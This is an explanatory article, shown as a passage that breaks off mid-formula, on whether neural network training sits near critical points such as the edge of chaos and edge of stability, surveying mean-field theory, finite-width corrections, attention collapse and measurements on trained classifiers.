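# Does neural network training sit near critical points, and does that make it harder to predict?

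## What it means for a network to be near a critical point

A critical point is the value of a setting at which a system's long-run behaviour changes in kind. Iron, for example, can hold a permanent magnetization only below about 770 °C. Physicists take a special interest in critical points because small disturbances to a system near one last a long time and spread far. In the 1980s some physicists began using the same tools to study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's AI. Researchers have since found networks close to various boundaries between kinds of behaviour before training starts, during training, and when a new ability appears.

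"Critical" has at least four meanings in this literature, and they have different consequences for predicting what a network will do. In some cases, being near a critical point may make training hard to predict, because a system at a boundary could go either way.

### The parts of a training run

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

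Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. The loss is a formula that turns the network's errors on the training examples into one number, and gradient descent lowers that number step by step. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The size of the move is the gradient times the learning rate, η. Using the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so most training uses a fresh random sample of examples, called a batch, which makes the gradient a noisy estimate. The program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. To find when an ability appeared, researchers usually test successive checkpoints.

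The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights. The curvature is how quickly that slope changes, and it differs by direction. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

### Four uses of one word

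The order-chaos boundary, or edge of chaos, separates networks in which a small difference between two inputs shrinks from layer to layer from those in which it grows. On the boundary, the growth factor χ, by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance between inputs, equals 1, so the difference neither shrinks nor grows. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) describe the boundary as a curve in the plane of two variances, that of the random weights and that of the random biases. Along that curve, the correlation between two inputs persists to unlimited depth. They do not expect trained networks to stay near the curve, because a task introduces its own scales.

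The edge of stability describes the optimizer's behavior over time, measured in training steps. A network is at this edge when the learning rate is about the largest that the local curvature allows. The definition doesn't refer to layers, so a network could be at the edge of stability while its signals are well inside the ordered or the chaotic regime. The 2024 paper *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* suggests that the two edges may be related, but leaves the relation to further research.

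A third use covers transitions in what a network learns as the amount of data, the size of the network or the length of training grows. The oldest example is the perceptron, a network of a single unit, with N weights and the task of reproducing random yes-or-no labels for P random examples. In *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) review the finding that as P/N rises towards 2, the region of weight space that fits every label shrinks to nothing, and that past 2 there is typically no solution. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the limit is about 0.83. Data and size are ordinary settings, but training time is harder to treat as one because the theory describes where a system settles, and a network in mid-training has not settled.

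Mathematicians also call a point where the gradient is zero a critical point, though "stationary point" is less confusing. It may be a minimum, or a saddle, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Gabrié and colleagues cite numerical work in which stationary points with high loss were mostly saddles, which is reassuring for optimization because the loss can still decrease from a saddle. But we can't infer from a system being near a stationary point whether a small change in some setting would qualitatively change its behaviour.

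### Continuous and first-order transitions

The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies, and the order parameter is the quantity whose change marks the new behaviour. For iron, these are temperature and magnetization. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the control parameter is the number of training examples, and the order parameters measure how strongly a small network uses each of two patterns for combining information from different positions in a text.

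Physicists often describe a transition with a simple landscape, a function S(m) of the order parameter m, and suppose that the system settles at its lowest point. A standard example is

S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive,

where r depends on the control parameter. While r is positive there is one valley, at m = 0. When r turns negative, that spot becomes a small hill with a valley on each side, at m = ±√(−r/u). Just past the threshold these valleys lie very close to zero, so m grows without a jump, and the transition is continuous.

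As a system approaches such a transition, r falls toward zero and the valley flattens, because r is the curvature at the bottom. The force that pulls a displaced system back is proportional to r, so the time it needs to return grows as 1/r, an effect called critical slowing down. Random fluctuations also grow as this restoring force weakens.

In a first-order transition, the landscape has two valleys with a ridge between them. Changing the control parameter makes one valley deeper and the other shallower, and the transition happens when they are equally deep. The lowest point then switches from one valley to the other, and m jumps. The old valley doesn't have to flatten before this happens, so, as Lavie and colleagues point out, there may be no smooth precursor in the order parameter.

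A real system can also stay in the old valley after the other has become deeper. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes this in simplified, purely linear networks with more than two hidden layers. Noise only rarely carries the network over the ridge, so the switch depends on the history of the run, an effect physicists call hysteresis. If noise doesn't move it, the system stays until the old valley disappears, which is called a fold bifurcation. Before that happens, the valley flattens and the system recovers more slowly from disturbances. So whether a first-order transition comes with a warning depends on whether noise moves the system early.

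A milder possibility is a crossover, a fast change that would stay smooth however large the system became. On a plot of test scores, it can look just like a transition.

### What counts as evidence

Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of infinite size. In any finite system the curves are smooth, which makes the critical point hard to locate, as Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026) note in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*. Physicists therefore look for several trends together. A length or a time should grow without limit as the control parameter nears its critical value, as the correlation depth does at the order-chaos boundary. Fluctuations should grow, and so should the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push. These signs should sharpen as the system gets larger. Ideally, the curves from systems of different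 sizes fall onto a single curve after rescaling.

The requirement about size is the one that studies of neural networks most easily skip, and it can change the verdict. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a peak in susceptibility early in training, as correlated groups of neurons form, and classes the event as a continuous phase transition. Yet the effect fades in larger models. A true transition should become sharper with size, so the fading counts against that label unless there is a separate reason for it. (The paper proposes one, that larger models put more of their neurons to work.)

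A steep curve is even weaker evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with model size while the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a threshold, so the benchmark result jumps even though the score does not. Something similar happens when a test of ten-digit sums gives credit only for a perfect answer. If the model gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, it answers about 11% of the questions correctly; at 95% per digit, it answers about 60% correctly.

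Power laws need the most caution because they are easily mistaken for proof of criticality. In a power law, the frequency of events of size s is proportional to s raised to a fixed negative power, so no size is typical. Critical systems produce power laws, and neuroscientists who found them in bursts of brain activity proposed that the brain runs near a critical point. Others have since extended the comparison to language models. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) object to this inference in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*. They argue that it is backwards, since although criticality implies the absence of a typical size, many other mechanisms also produce it. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) replaced a network's units with independent random sources and got the same power laws, even though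 the sources did not interact and so had no collective transition to be near.

A stricter test uses three exponents: one for the sizes of the bursts, one for their durations, and one for how average size grows with duration. At a critical point, the first two determine the third. But according to Sipling and colleagues, the same relation holds in any system without a typical size, critical or not. This weakens part of the case that Ghavasieh and colleagues make for untrained networks. They measured an exponent of 1.53 where the relation gives 1.59, a decent match, but they had chosen the weight variance for each network by looking for the straightest line on the plot. Their better evidence doesn't depend on power laws. The theory of very wide networks puts a transition at a weight variance of 1 when there are no biases. In their experiments on recognizing handwritten digits, the variance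 at which training began to succeed moved closer to 1 as they widened the network from 200 to 600 units per layer.

A network can also be at a critical point without producing a clean power law. In *Identification of criticality in neuronal avalanches*, Taylor, Hartley and colleagues (2012) constructed a finite model that sits exactly at a critical point and showed that its bursts do not follow a strict power law.

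### One multiplier, two limits

Along a single direction in weight space with curvature λ, the loss is ½λw², where w is the displacement from the minimum. The slope is λw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w. Every step therefore multiplies the displacement by the same number, 1 − ηλ.

If ηλ is below 1, the displacement shrinks and stays on the same side of the minimum. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights diverge. The limit of stability is therefore a curvature of λ = 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

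Training on batches adds noise to the gradient, a case that *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) solves exactly. If the noise has variance σ², the displacement keeps fluctuating, and its variance approaches ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). The correlation between the displacement at one step and at the next equals the multiplier. The values below are for three curvatures with η = 0.01.

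| Curvature λ | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | What happens to a displacement | Correlation one step apart | Correlation two steps apart | Variance under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.99 | shrinks 1% a step, same side | +0.99 | +0.98 | 0.0050σ² |
| 100 | 0 | gone after one step | 0 | 0 | 0.0001σ² |
| 199 | −0.99 | shrinks 1% a step, changes side each time | −0.99 | +0.98 | 0.0050σ² |

Recovery is slow at both extremes, where a displacement takes 69 steps to lose half its size and the variance is fifty times that of the middle case. At λ = 199 the network is at the edge of stability, bouncing between the walls of a steep valley, while at λ = 1 it drifts along a nearly flat floor. The variance is the same in both cases in this example, but the correlation from one step to the next is strongly negative in the steep direction and strongly positive in the flat one.

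The same contrast appears outside machine learning. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) simulated five types of transition in systems that move in steps, and variance rose before all five. The one-step correlation fell before a period-doubling, where the multiplier reaches −1, and rose before a fold, where it reaches +1. They also used recordings from drug-treated clusters of chick heart cells. In some of these, the time between beats began to alternate between long and short, which is a period-doubling. Beforehand, the variance mostly rose while the correlation fell.

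In real training, batch noise is usually larger in steep directions. Under a common approximation, which Liu and colleagues call somewhat crude, the noise is proportional to the curvature. The variance at λ = 199 is then 199 times that at λ = 1, but the correlations don't change. The correlations do depend on how often the weights are recorded. Recording them only every second step gives +0.98 in both directions, which hides the difference between the two, and checkpoints a thousand steps apart show no detectable correlation. The informative sign of an approaching change is curvature that falls towards zero over time at a fixed learning rate. A multiplier near +1 is not enough by itself, because a direction that the data hardly constrain has one throughout training, and lowering the learning rate pushes every multiplier towards +1 without changing the landscape.

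### Predicting what, exactly?

"Predictable" can also mean several things. Someone may want to forecast the course of the loss, the time of a sudden change, or the network's behaviour afterwards, and success at one does not imply success at the others. Lavie and colleagues observe that researchers understand well how loss falls with more data and larger models, but are far worse at predicting how particular capabilities develop.

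The edge of stability mainly affects the loss. A displacement of a given size raises the loss 199 times as much at λ = 199 as at λ = 1, so the loss curve shows bouncing in a steep direction but barely registers drift along a flat one. The bouncing doesn't necessarily make training hard to predict, though. In real networks, the oscillation pushes the sharpness back down and holds it near 2/η, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives a smooth path that accurately tracks gradient descent over the long run.

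How well the time of a sudden change can be predicted depends on the type of transition. Slowing down can in principle give a warning before a continuous transition or a fold, if someone measures the right direction often enough. But *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* presents ecological models that collapse without such a warning. Bury and colleagues note that variance and correlation can fail as signals when noise carries a system over a ridge. In that case, a forecaster can at best give the probability of a transition at each step.

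Knowing when a transition will happen is not enough to predict which behaviour will result. In the landscape with two valleys at ±√(−r/u), one could calculate to any precision when r will cross zero and still not know which valley the system will settle into. Often this is harmless, since flipping the signs of two sets of weights together can leave a network's outputs unchanged. It matters when the alternatives agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere, because then a forecaster cannot work out which one the network has taken from the loss or the timing of the transition.

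## Signals passing through a network at initialization

Researchers can calculate the order-chaos boundary more exactly than any other critical point they have found in neural networks. It concerns untrained networks. The standard case is a deep, fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

### From the weight variance to the growth factor

Suppose that each layer has N units and that z_j is the input to unit j. The input to unit i in the next layer is then

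z_i′ = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j) + b_i,

where W_ij are the weights, b_i is the bias and φ is the nonlinear function. The usual example for φ is tanh, an S-shaped curve that has slope 1 at zero and flattens out at −1 and +1. Initialization draws each weight at random with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias with mean zero and variance σ_b². The division by N keeps the sum about the same size however wide the layer is. These two numbers, the weight variance σ_w² and the bias variance σ_b², are the control parameters.

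In a wide layer, each z_i′ is a sum of many independent terms, so the values across the layer follow a bell curve. Its mean square, q, then describes the strength of the signal, and it changes from one layer to the next according to the variance map

q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q ζ)²] + σ_b²,

where ζ is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. Repeating the map brings q to a fixed point q*, where q′ = q. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that this often takes only about four layers.

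Now send in two nearly identical inputs, which differ by a small amount δ_j at unit j. The nonlinearity turns this difference into φ′(z_j)δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The weights mix these differences and multiply their mean square by σ_w². The bias cancels because both inputs receive the same one. The growth factor is therefore

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²].

In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, the signals from different inputs converge as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, the signals from nearby inputs separate, but only up to a point, because tanh is bounded. The correlation between two inputs' signals settles at the same value below 1 whether the inputs are two unrelated photographs or two copies of one photograph with a single pixel changed. In both phases, the signals in deep layers no longer reflect how similar the inputs were.

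The line χ = 1 separates the phases. Larger weights amplify differences between inputs, but biases push units onto the flat parts of tanh, which shrink those differences, so a network with larger biases needs larger weights to stay on the line. The weight variance on the line rises from 1 with no biases to about 1.76 at a bias variance of 0.05.

### What a few percent does over many layers

Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the same weights and slopes. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that each layer multiplies the gradient's squared size by the same χ. They checked this in random 240-layer networks, where gradients vanished in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic phase. The table shows the effect of 100 layers.

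| χ | Small squared distance after 100 layers | Size of the gradient after 100 layers | Depth scale 1/\|ln χ\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% of the original | 7.7% | 19 layers |
| 0.99 | 37% | 61% | 99 layers |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | infinite |
| 1.01 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 100 layers |
| 1.05 | about 130 times | 11 times | 20 layers |

The depth scale is the number of layers over which a squared distance changes by a factor of e, about 2.7. It grows without limit as χ approaches 1.

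Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can learn only if information about its inputs passes all the way through. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two standard image sets, with weight variances from 1 to 4. Training succeeded up to a depth of about six times the depth scale, a factor they had no explanation for. On the chaotic side, they used a related scale, calculated at the correlation that pairs of inputs settle to. The rule held for both image sets, two optimizers and different lengths of training.

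By that rule, a network with χ = 0.95 could have up to about 117 layers and still learn, even though only 0.6% of a small squared distance survives after 100 layers. A shallow network can therefore start well away from the line, and the precision required increases with depth.

Networks trained with dropout have no critical line to start from. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random selection of units each time the network processes an example. Two identical inputs then have different units switched off, so their signals differ and cannot settle into perfect agreement. As a result, the depth scale stays finite at every initialization setting. In the experiments, dropping 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

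### Scaling at the boundary

This transition meets physicists' strict standards. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an epidemic-like process that can die out but cannot restart. Two signals that become identical in one layer stay identical in every later layer, so the system can enter the ordered state but not leave it. The paper's order parameter is the decorrelation, ρ, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two signals.

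For very wide, fully connected networks, Tamai and colleagues showed that the final value of ρ rises in proportion to the distance past the line, while the depth scale is inversely proportional to that distance. After rescaling, the curves for several smooth nonlinear functions coincided. The curves for networks 50 to 400 units wide also coincided after they divided the depth by the width and multiplied ρ by the width. Convolutional networks, in which a unit takes input only from nearby positions, instead followed the exponents of directed percolation, a standard model of spreading between neighbours. The evidence for convolutional networks is a little weaker because they chose the critical weight variance that made the curves coincide.

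The same work shows that the line preserves less than its definition suggests. On it, a very small ρ stays constant, but larger values fall roughly as

ρ_l = ρ_0 / (1 + κρ_0 l),

where l is the number of layers and κ depends on the position along the line. At one point that they studied, κ is 0.23. After 100 layers there, a starting ρ of 1 falls to 0.04, while a starting ρ of 0.01 falls only to 0.008. One pair of inputs was a hundred times less alike than the other, and is now five times less alike. This is far gentler than the exponential loss away from the line, but it still adds up.

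### Narrow networks have a different boundary

All the formulas so far assume infinitely wide layers. In a real layer, the average over N units fluctuates, so the growth factor differs a little from layer to layer. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) calculates how these fluctuations shift the boundary.

Each layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor, which adds a random step to its logarithm, so the logarithm follows a random walk. The average step is ln χ + a/N, where a is a negative number that depends on the nonlinear function and the position on the line. It is negative because a percentage decrease outweighs an equal percentage increase when the two are multiplied. For example, if each layer multiplies the distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one of each gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the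 distance shrinks in most networks.

To stop that shrinkage, χ has to be slightly above 1. For tanh networks of width N with a bias variance of 0.05, this raises the boundary's weight variance by about 8/N, which takes it from 1.76 to 1.88 at a width of 64. At that width, moving from the old boundary to the corrected one raised the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output from 0.08 to 0.83 of its value at the output.

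Earlier studies disagreed about whether the boundary moves. Simulations of individual networks found it at larger weights, while calculations of averages over many networks found no shift. Caesar explains that the typical network and the average over networks have different boundaries. If the logarithm of a distance has mean m and variance v, the typical distance is e^m but the average distance is about e^(m + v/2), because a few networks with very large distances raise the average. On the old line, m falls by 1.68/N per layer while v/2 rises by about 2.00/N, so the typical distance shrinks while the logarithm of the average distance grows by roughly 0.3/N per layer. The boundary for the typical distance is therefore at larger weights than the old line, and the boundary for the average is at smaller ones. The earlier calculations missed both shifts because their approximation breaks down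 once the depth is comparable to the width.

A single network will most likely be close to the typical case, so the upward shift is what matters in practice. This shift also explains why, in work by Ghavasieh and colleagues, the weight variance at which networks without biases began to train fell towards 1 as the networks grew wider. Caesar puts the boundary for such networks at 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256.

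The correction removes the random walk's drift but not its randomness. On the old line, the middle half of the networks had squared gradients between 0.015 and 0.38 times the value at the output, a 25-fold range due entirely to the random draw of the weights. This spread grows with the ratio of depth to width, so the growth factor alone is a poor predictor for an individual network that is much deeper than it is wide.

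### A good starting point needs more than χ = 1

Caesar also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, a hundred under each of several initialization rules. The networks were 64 units wide and used tanh, with no other training aids. These are the average test accuracies after two passes through the data.

| Initialization | Position | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight variance 1/3, no biases | far into the ordered phase | 11.4% | 11.4% |
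| Weight variance 1, no biases | the end of the infinite-width line | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Weight variance 2, no biases | chaotic phase | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Small biases | further along the infinite-width line | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Small or no biases | the line corrected for width | 95.2% | 90.3% |

The networks in the top row learned nothing, since their signal shrinks threefold at every layer and is gone after about a dozen. At 32 layers, all the others did nearly equally well, including those in the chaotic phase. Position became important at 96 layers, and there it mattered not only whether a network was on the line but where. The second and fourth rows both lie on the infinite-width line, yet they are 18 points apart. (Part of that gap comes from the first layer, which the last two rules scale differently.)

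The correction for width, however, made little difference to the results. The one-point gap between the last two rows at 96 layers is within the statistical error. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, with a thousand networks per rule, accuracies differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, though the corrected networks needed 4% fewer steps to reach a given training accuracy. The theory of the shift is a convincing account of signals and gradients in untrained networks, but these experiments give little reason to expect the correction to improve trained ones.

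Position along the line matters because of two opposite problems. At the low end, the signal is so weak that tanh is almost linear, so the network can represent only linear functions. Further up, tanh saturates. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained 100-layer networks at many points along the line and found that, at ordinary learning rates, accuracy dropped beyond a weight variance of about 2.5. With smaller learning rates, the drop came at a higher variance, so part of the problem was slow learning. They conclude that starting on the line is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

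Tamai and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the product of κ and the depth. If the product is too small, a network on the line learns slowly, as if it were in the ordered phase. If the product is too large, the network treats every pair of different inputs as equally unrelated and generalizes badly, as if it were in the chaotic phase. The acceptable range is wide and depends on the data. Caesar's measurements suggest a more specific target of about 2, but they come from small tests and cover only tanh networks.

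*Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) studied activation functions that output exactly zero unless the input passes a threshold, which saves computation. For these functions, setting χ to 1 can also make the variance map's fixed point q* unstable from above. Once a random fluctuation takes it past q*, the signal grows exponentially with depth, and deep networks fail to train. Capping the functions' output fixed this, and fully connected networks with 85% of their outputs at zero then matched the accuracy of ordinary ones.

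"Necessary" also needs a qualification, since the chaotic networks in the table reached 93.9% at 32 layers. Being near the line is necessary for very deep networks of this plain design, which most modern networks don't use.

### Skip connections and normalization

A skip connection, or residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a change. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) analysed random networks with skip connections. With tanh, each layer adds a bounded amount to a growing total, so later layers change it by smaller and smaller proportions. The correlation between two inputs then approaches its final value as a power of depth, rather than exponentially as in a plain network. Gradients typically do not vanish. They can still grow, but more slowly than exponentially in most of the cases Yang and Schoenholz studied.

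Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering near the boundary for many layers, so at practical depths they are still close to it, though not exactly on it. The choice of variances is therefore less delicate, but it still matters. The best values depend on depth and differ from those given by the standard rules for plain networks. Yang and Schoenholz's model had no normalization or convolutional layers, so these results may not carry over to the residual networks used in practice.

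LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, rescales the numbers in each layer to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which stops the signal strength from drifting. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, showed that a suitable combination of LayerNorm and skip connections makes a network critical whatever the initial variances. Such a network starts at the critical point without any tuning. Finding that a modern network starts near criticality is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond its design.

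### Attention has a transition to stay away from

Language models use transformers, in which layers like those above alternate with attention layers. An attention layer replaces the numbers that represent each token with a weighted average over the tokens in the text. To get the averaging weights, it multiplies the tokens by two matrices (the query and key weights), uses the results to compute a score for every pair of tokens, and takes exponentials of the scores. The distance that matters here is between tokens in the same text.

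*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) found a sharp transition as the scale of the initial query and key weights increases. The paper writes the standard deviation of the attention scores as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens in the text. Below a critical β, which is √2 for unrelated tokens of standard size, no score dominates, so each token receives roughly the average of all tokens. The tokens then become identical, which is called rank collapse. Above the critical β, a few large scores dominate the exponentials, and each token attends to only a handful of others, chosen by the random weights. This is called entropy collapse, and it makes training unstable.

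Skip connections can repair rank collapse, because they carry each token's own numbers past the averaging, but they can't repair entropy collapse. The recommendation is therefore to start below the transition, with skip connections strong enough for the network's depth. In a test with 60-layer transformers trained on short stories, networks initialized in this region learned, while those initialized in either collapsed region failed. For texts of realistic length, the transition is gradual and begins at around half the critical β, which is a reason to start well below the critical value. A common choice of weight variance, 1 divided by the number of values per token, gives scores a standard deviation of 1. For a text of 1,024 tokens, β is then 0.38, about a quarter of the critical value.

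This differs from the advice for plain networks, where the best place to start is on the line, and from an earlier proposal for transformers. According to *Homogenized Transformers* (2026), that earlier work found one transition for signals going forward and another for gradients going backward, and recommended starting where the two meet. The calculation by Giorlandino and Goldt shows why vanishing gradients need not prevent training below the transition. The gradients of the query and key weights vanish there at the very start, but other gradients pass through the skip connections, and the first update breaks the symmetry that made the query and key gradients vanish. Their theory is exact only for very long texts and for models in which every token can attend to every other. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to earlier ones, and the theory is an approximation for tokens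 late in the text.

### A choice made before the first step

Engineers choose the weight variance, the bias variance and the layer layout before training begins. If a network starts near the order-chaos boundary, someone either chose settings that put it there or used a design that does so automatically. The choice affects whether training makes progress and how fast.

Starting on the corrected line can also make the result easier to predict. In Caesar's 96-layer tests, 84 of the 100 networks that started there finished within three percentage points of their median accuracy. Only 35 did under the rule with a weight variance of 1 and no biases, which puts networks of that width in the ordered phase.

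The phase a network starts in may have little lasting effect on the trained model. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) took trained language models and replaced the weights inside their layers with random ones at various scales, which gave 156 untrained networks. In most of these, text passing through the network drifted either towards collapse, with little variation among its tokens, or towards noise, with documents hard to tell apart, depending largely on the scale of the weights. Eight trained models from five families all settled in the same region between the two. This shows that models with different designs and training recipes can end up in a similar state. None of the 156 networks was trained, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether a badly initialized network would reach that region.

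The initial variances can't serve as the control parameter for a sudden change halfway through training, because they stay fixed while the weights move. An explanation of the change has to involve something that varies during the run. Two runs can start with the same χ but learn from different data, and only one of them may show a jump.

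## Where trained networks end up relative to the order-chaos boundary

Training changes the weights, so a network that starts on the order-chaos boundary may not stay there. The growth factor χ is little help in locating the trained network, because its formula assumes random, independent weights, and training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. Researchers instead measure how strongly the trained network's output responds to small changes in its input.

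### Two measures for a finished network

Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, used two measures. One starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input number. Its largest singular value, Λ₀, is the factor by which the network stretches a tiny input change in the direction of greatest stretching. The Lyapunov exponent spreads this factor over the depth of the network:

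λ₀ = (1/m) ln Λ₀,

where m is the number of modules the signal passes through. For example, a network of 50 modules that stretches a small change 148-fold has an exponent of 0.1. Vock and Meisel read a positive exponent as chaotic, a negative one as ordered and zero as the boundary.

The other measure, the branching parameter σ, is the average absolute value of the network's outputs divided by that of its inputs. When σ is 1, activity neither dies out nor grows, so Σ = |1 − σ| measures the distance from the boundary. In random tanh networks 1,000 layers deep, the two measures gave the same weight scale for the boundary.

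However, χ averages over directions, while the exponent λ₀ measures stretching only in the most sensitive one, so the two can differ. For a very wide, purely linear random network with layers of equal width and χ = 1, random-matrix theory gives a greatest stretch of 5.3 after 10 layers and 20 after 150, so λ₀ is 0.17 at 10 layers and 0.02 at 150, although both networks are exactly on the boundary. A small positive exponent is therefore weak evidence of chaos, and adding layers can shrink it without changing where the network is relative to the boundary.

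### Eighty image classifiers

Vock and Meisel applied both measures to 80 trained models from the public Torchvision library. The models ranged from early convolutional networks to transformers, and all had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K. Every model had a positive exponent, so by this measure ordinary training had left them all on the chaotic side. The more accurate models had exponents closer to zero.

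Newer models were also closer to the boundary. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with year was −0.46 for λ₀ and −0.37 for Σ, and both measures fell more than tenfold over the decade. Accuracy rose over the same period, with a correlation with year of 0.72. But newer models also tend to be larger and deeper, and designers had made many other improvements during that time.

To separate these influences, Vock and Meisel fitted 15 mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each of 21 architecture families its own baseline accuracy. Each model used a different combination of four predictors: λ₀, Σ, the number of modules and the number of weights. Apart from the baselines, the size measures alone explained 7–20% of the variation in accuracy, and λ₀ and Σ alone explained 32–50%. All four predictors together explained over 60% and ranked best even after a penalty for extra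 predictors.

This partly addresses the concern about depth, as does the correlation between accuracy and Λ₀ itself, which is not divided by the number of modules. Age is a bigger problem because none of the regressions included the year. The family baselines absorb some of its effect, but not the effect of improvements in training methods within a family.

Comparing old and new weights for the same architectures controls for differences in design. Torchvision introduced a new training recipe in 2021 that raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points. Most of the retrained models also moved closer to the boundary, but the amounts varied widely. The median change in Λ₀ was −0.27, with an interquartile range of 17.7.

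Even here, the measures may reflect the size of the network's output scores rather than how signals travel through its layers. A classifier chooses the category with the highest score. Halving all the weights and biases in its last layer halves every score, which leaves its answers unchanged but also halves Λ₀ and σ. Rescaling the last layer could therefore bring any of the 80 models to an average exponent of zero without changing its accuracy. Label smoothing, which is common in modern training, discourages extreme scores, so it could lower both measures for reasons unrelated to the boundary. If closeness to the boundary does improve accuracy, it must do so by affecting what the network learns during training.

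Because all 80 exponents were positive, it is also unclear from the survey whether being closer to zero is better or whether lower is always better. Finding out would require pushing networks to negative exponents.

### Holding the exponent at zero

Vock and Meisel did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + α(λ_t − λ₀)²,

where λ_t is the target exponent and α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained small networks with two hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits, starting from four common initialization schemes. Ordinary training produced positive exponents under all four. With a target of zero, the exponent stayed near zero and test accuracy was higher under every scheme. They also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2. Accuracy peaked near zero, provided that the penalty was not so strong that it interfered with learning the digits.

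This is better evidence than the survey because it covers both sides of the boundary and changes the exponent deliberately. However, it comes from small networks on an easy task. The penalty on the Jacobian also limits how sharply the output can respond to irrelevant details of an image, which could help regardless of the distance to the boundary.

A second experiment trained one network on 2,000 tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet categories apart. Under ordinary training, the network gradually lost its ability to learn new tasks, and its exponent rose. An existing remedy, which resets units that contribute little, prevented much of the loss and kept the exponent lower. The penalty achieved the same improvement. When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against the exponent, the results for both remedies fell on a single curve. They conclude that distance from criticality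 controls accuracy. The match is striking because the remedies are so different, but both might act on some other property correlated with the exponent, such as the size of the weights.

Vock and Meisel's third experiment used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and can also generate new images from random numbers. They trained the first on handwritten digits and each later one on images from the one before, for 40 generations. The exponents began slightly above zero, approached zero around generations 15–25 and then dropped abruptly below it. At the same point, the images lost all their variety. A classifier trained to read the digits from the last generation's images was 10% accurate, no better than chance. With the penalty, the classifier reached 94.7%.

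Vock and Meisel say that loss of criticality governs this collapse, but the claim is partly circular. A generator that produces the same image for every input has a Jacobian of zero, so its exponent must be strongly negative. The drop in the exponent is therefore another measure of the collapse, and the penalty prevents it by ruling out a constant output. The earlier drift towards zero is more interesting because it might have served as a warning. If so, the direction of movement mattered more than closeness to the boundary, because one series of networks passed near zero before failing, while the penalized series stayed near zero and kept working.

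### A single run from order into chaos

To see what training itself does, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) followed a network over time in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*. The network was simple enough for theory to locate the boundary. It had one hidden layer of 784 tanh units, the same as the number of pixels in its input, and learned to classify small pictures of clothing. Because the layer's input and output are the same size, one can feed its output back in repeatedly and check whether two nearby inputs eventually merge. When the average weight is near zero, they merge if the weight variance, in the units of the previous section, is below 1.

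The network started well inside the ordered phase, at a variance of 0.25. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous updates to each new one, then pushed the variance up in a straight line:

variance = C + D · η/((1 − μ)B) · epochs,

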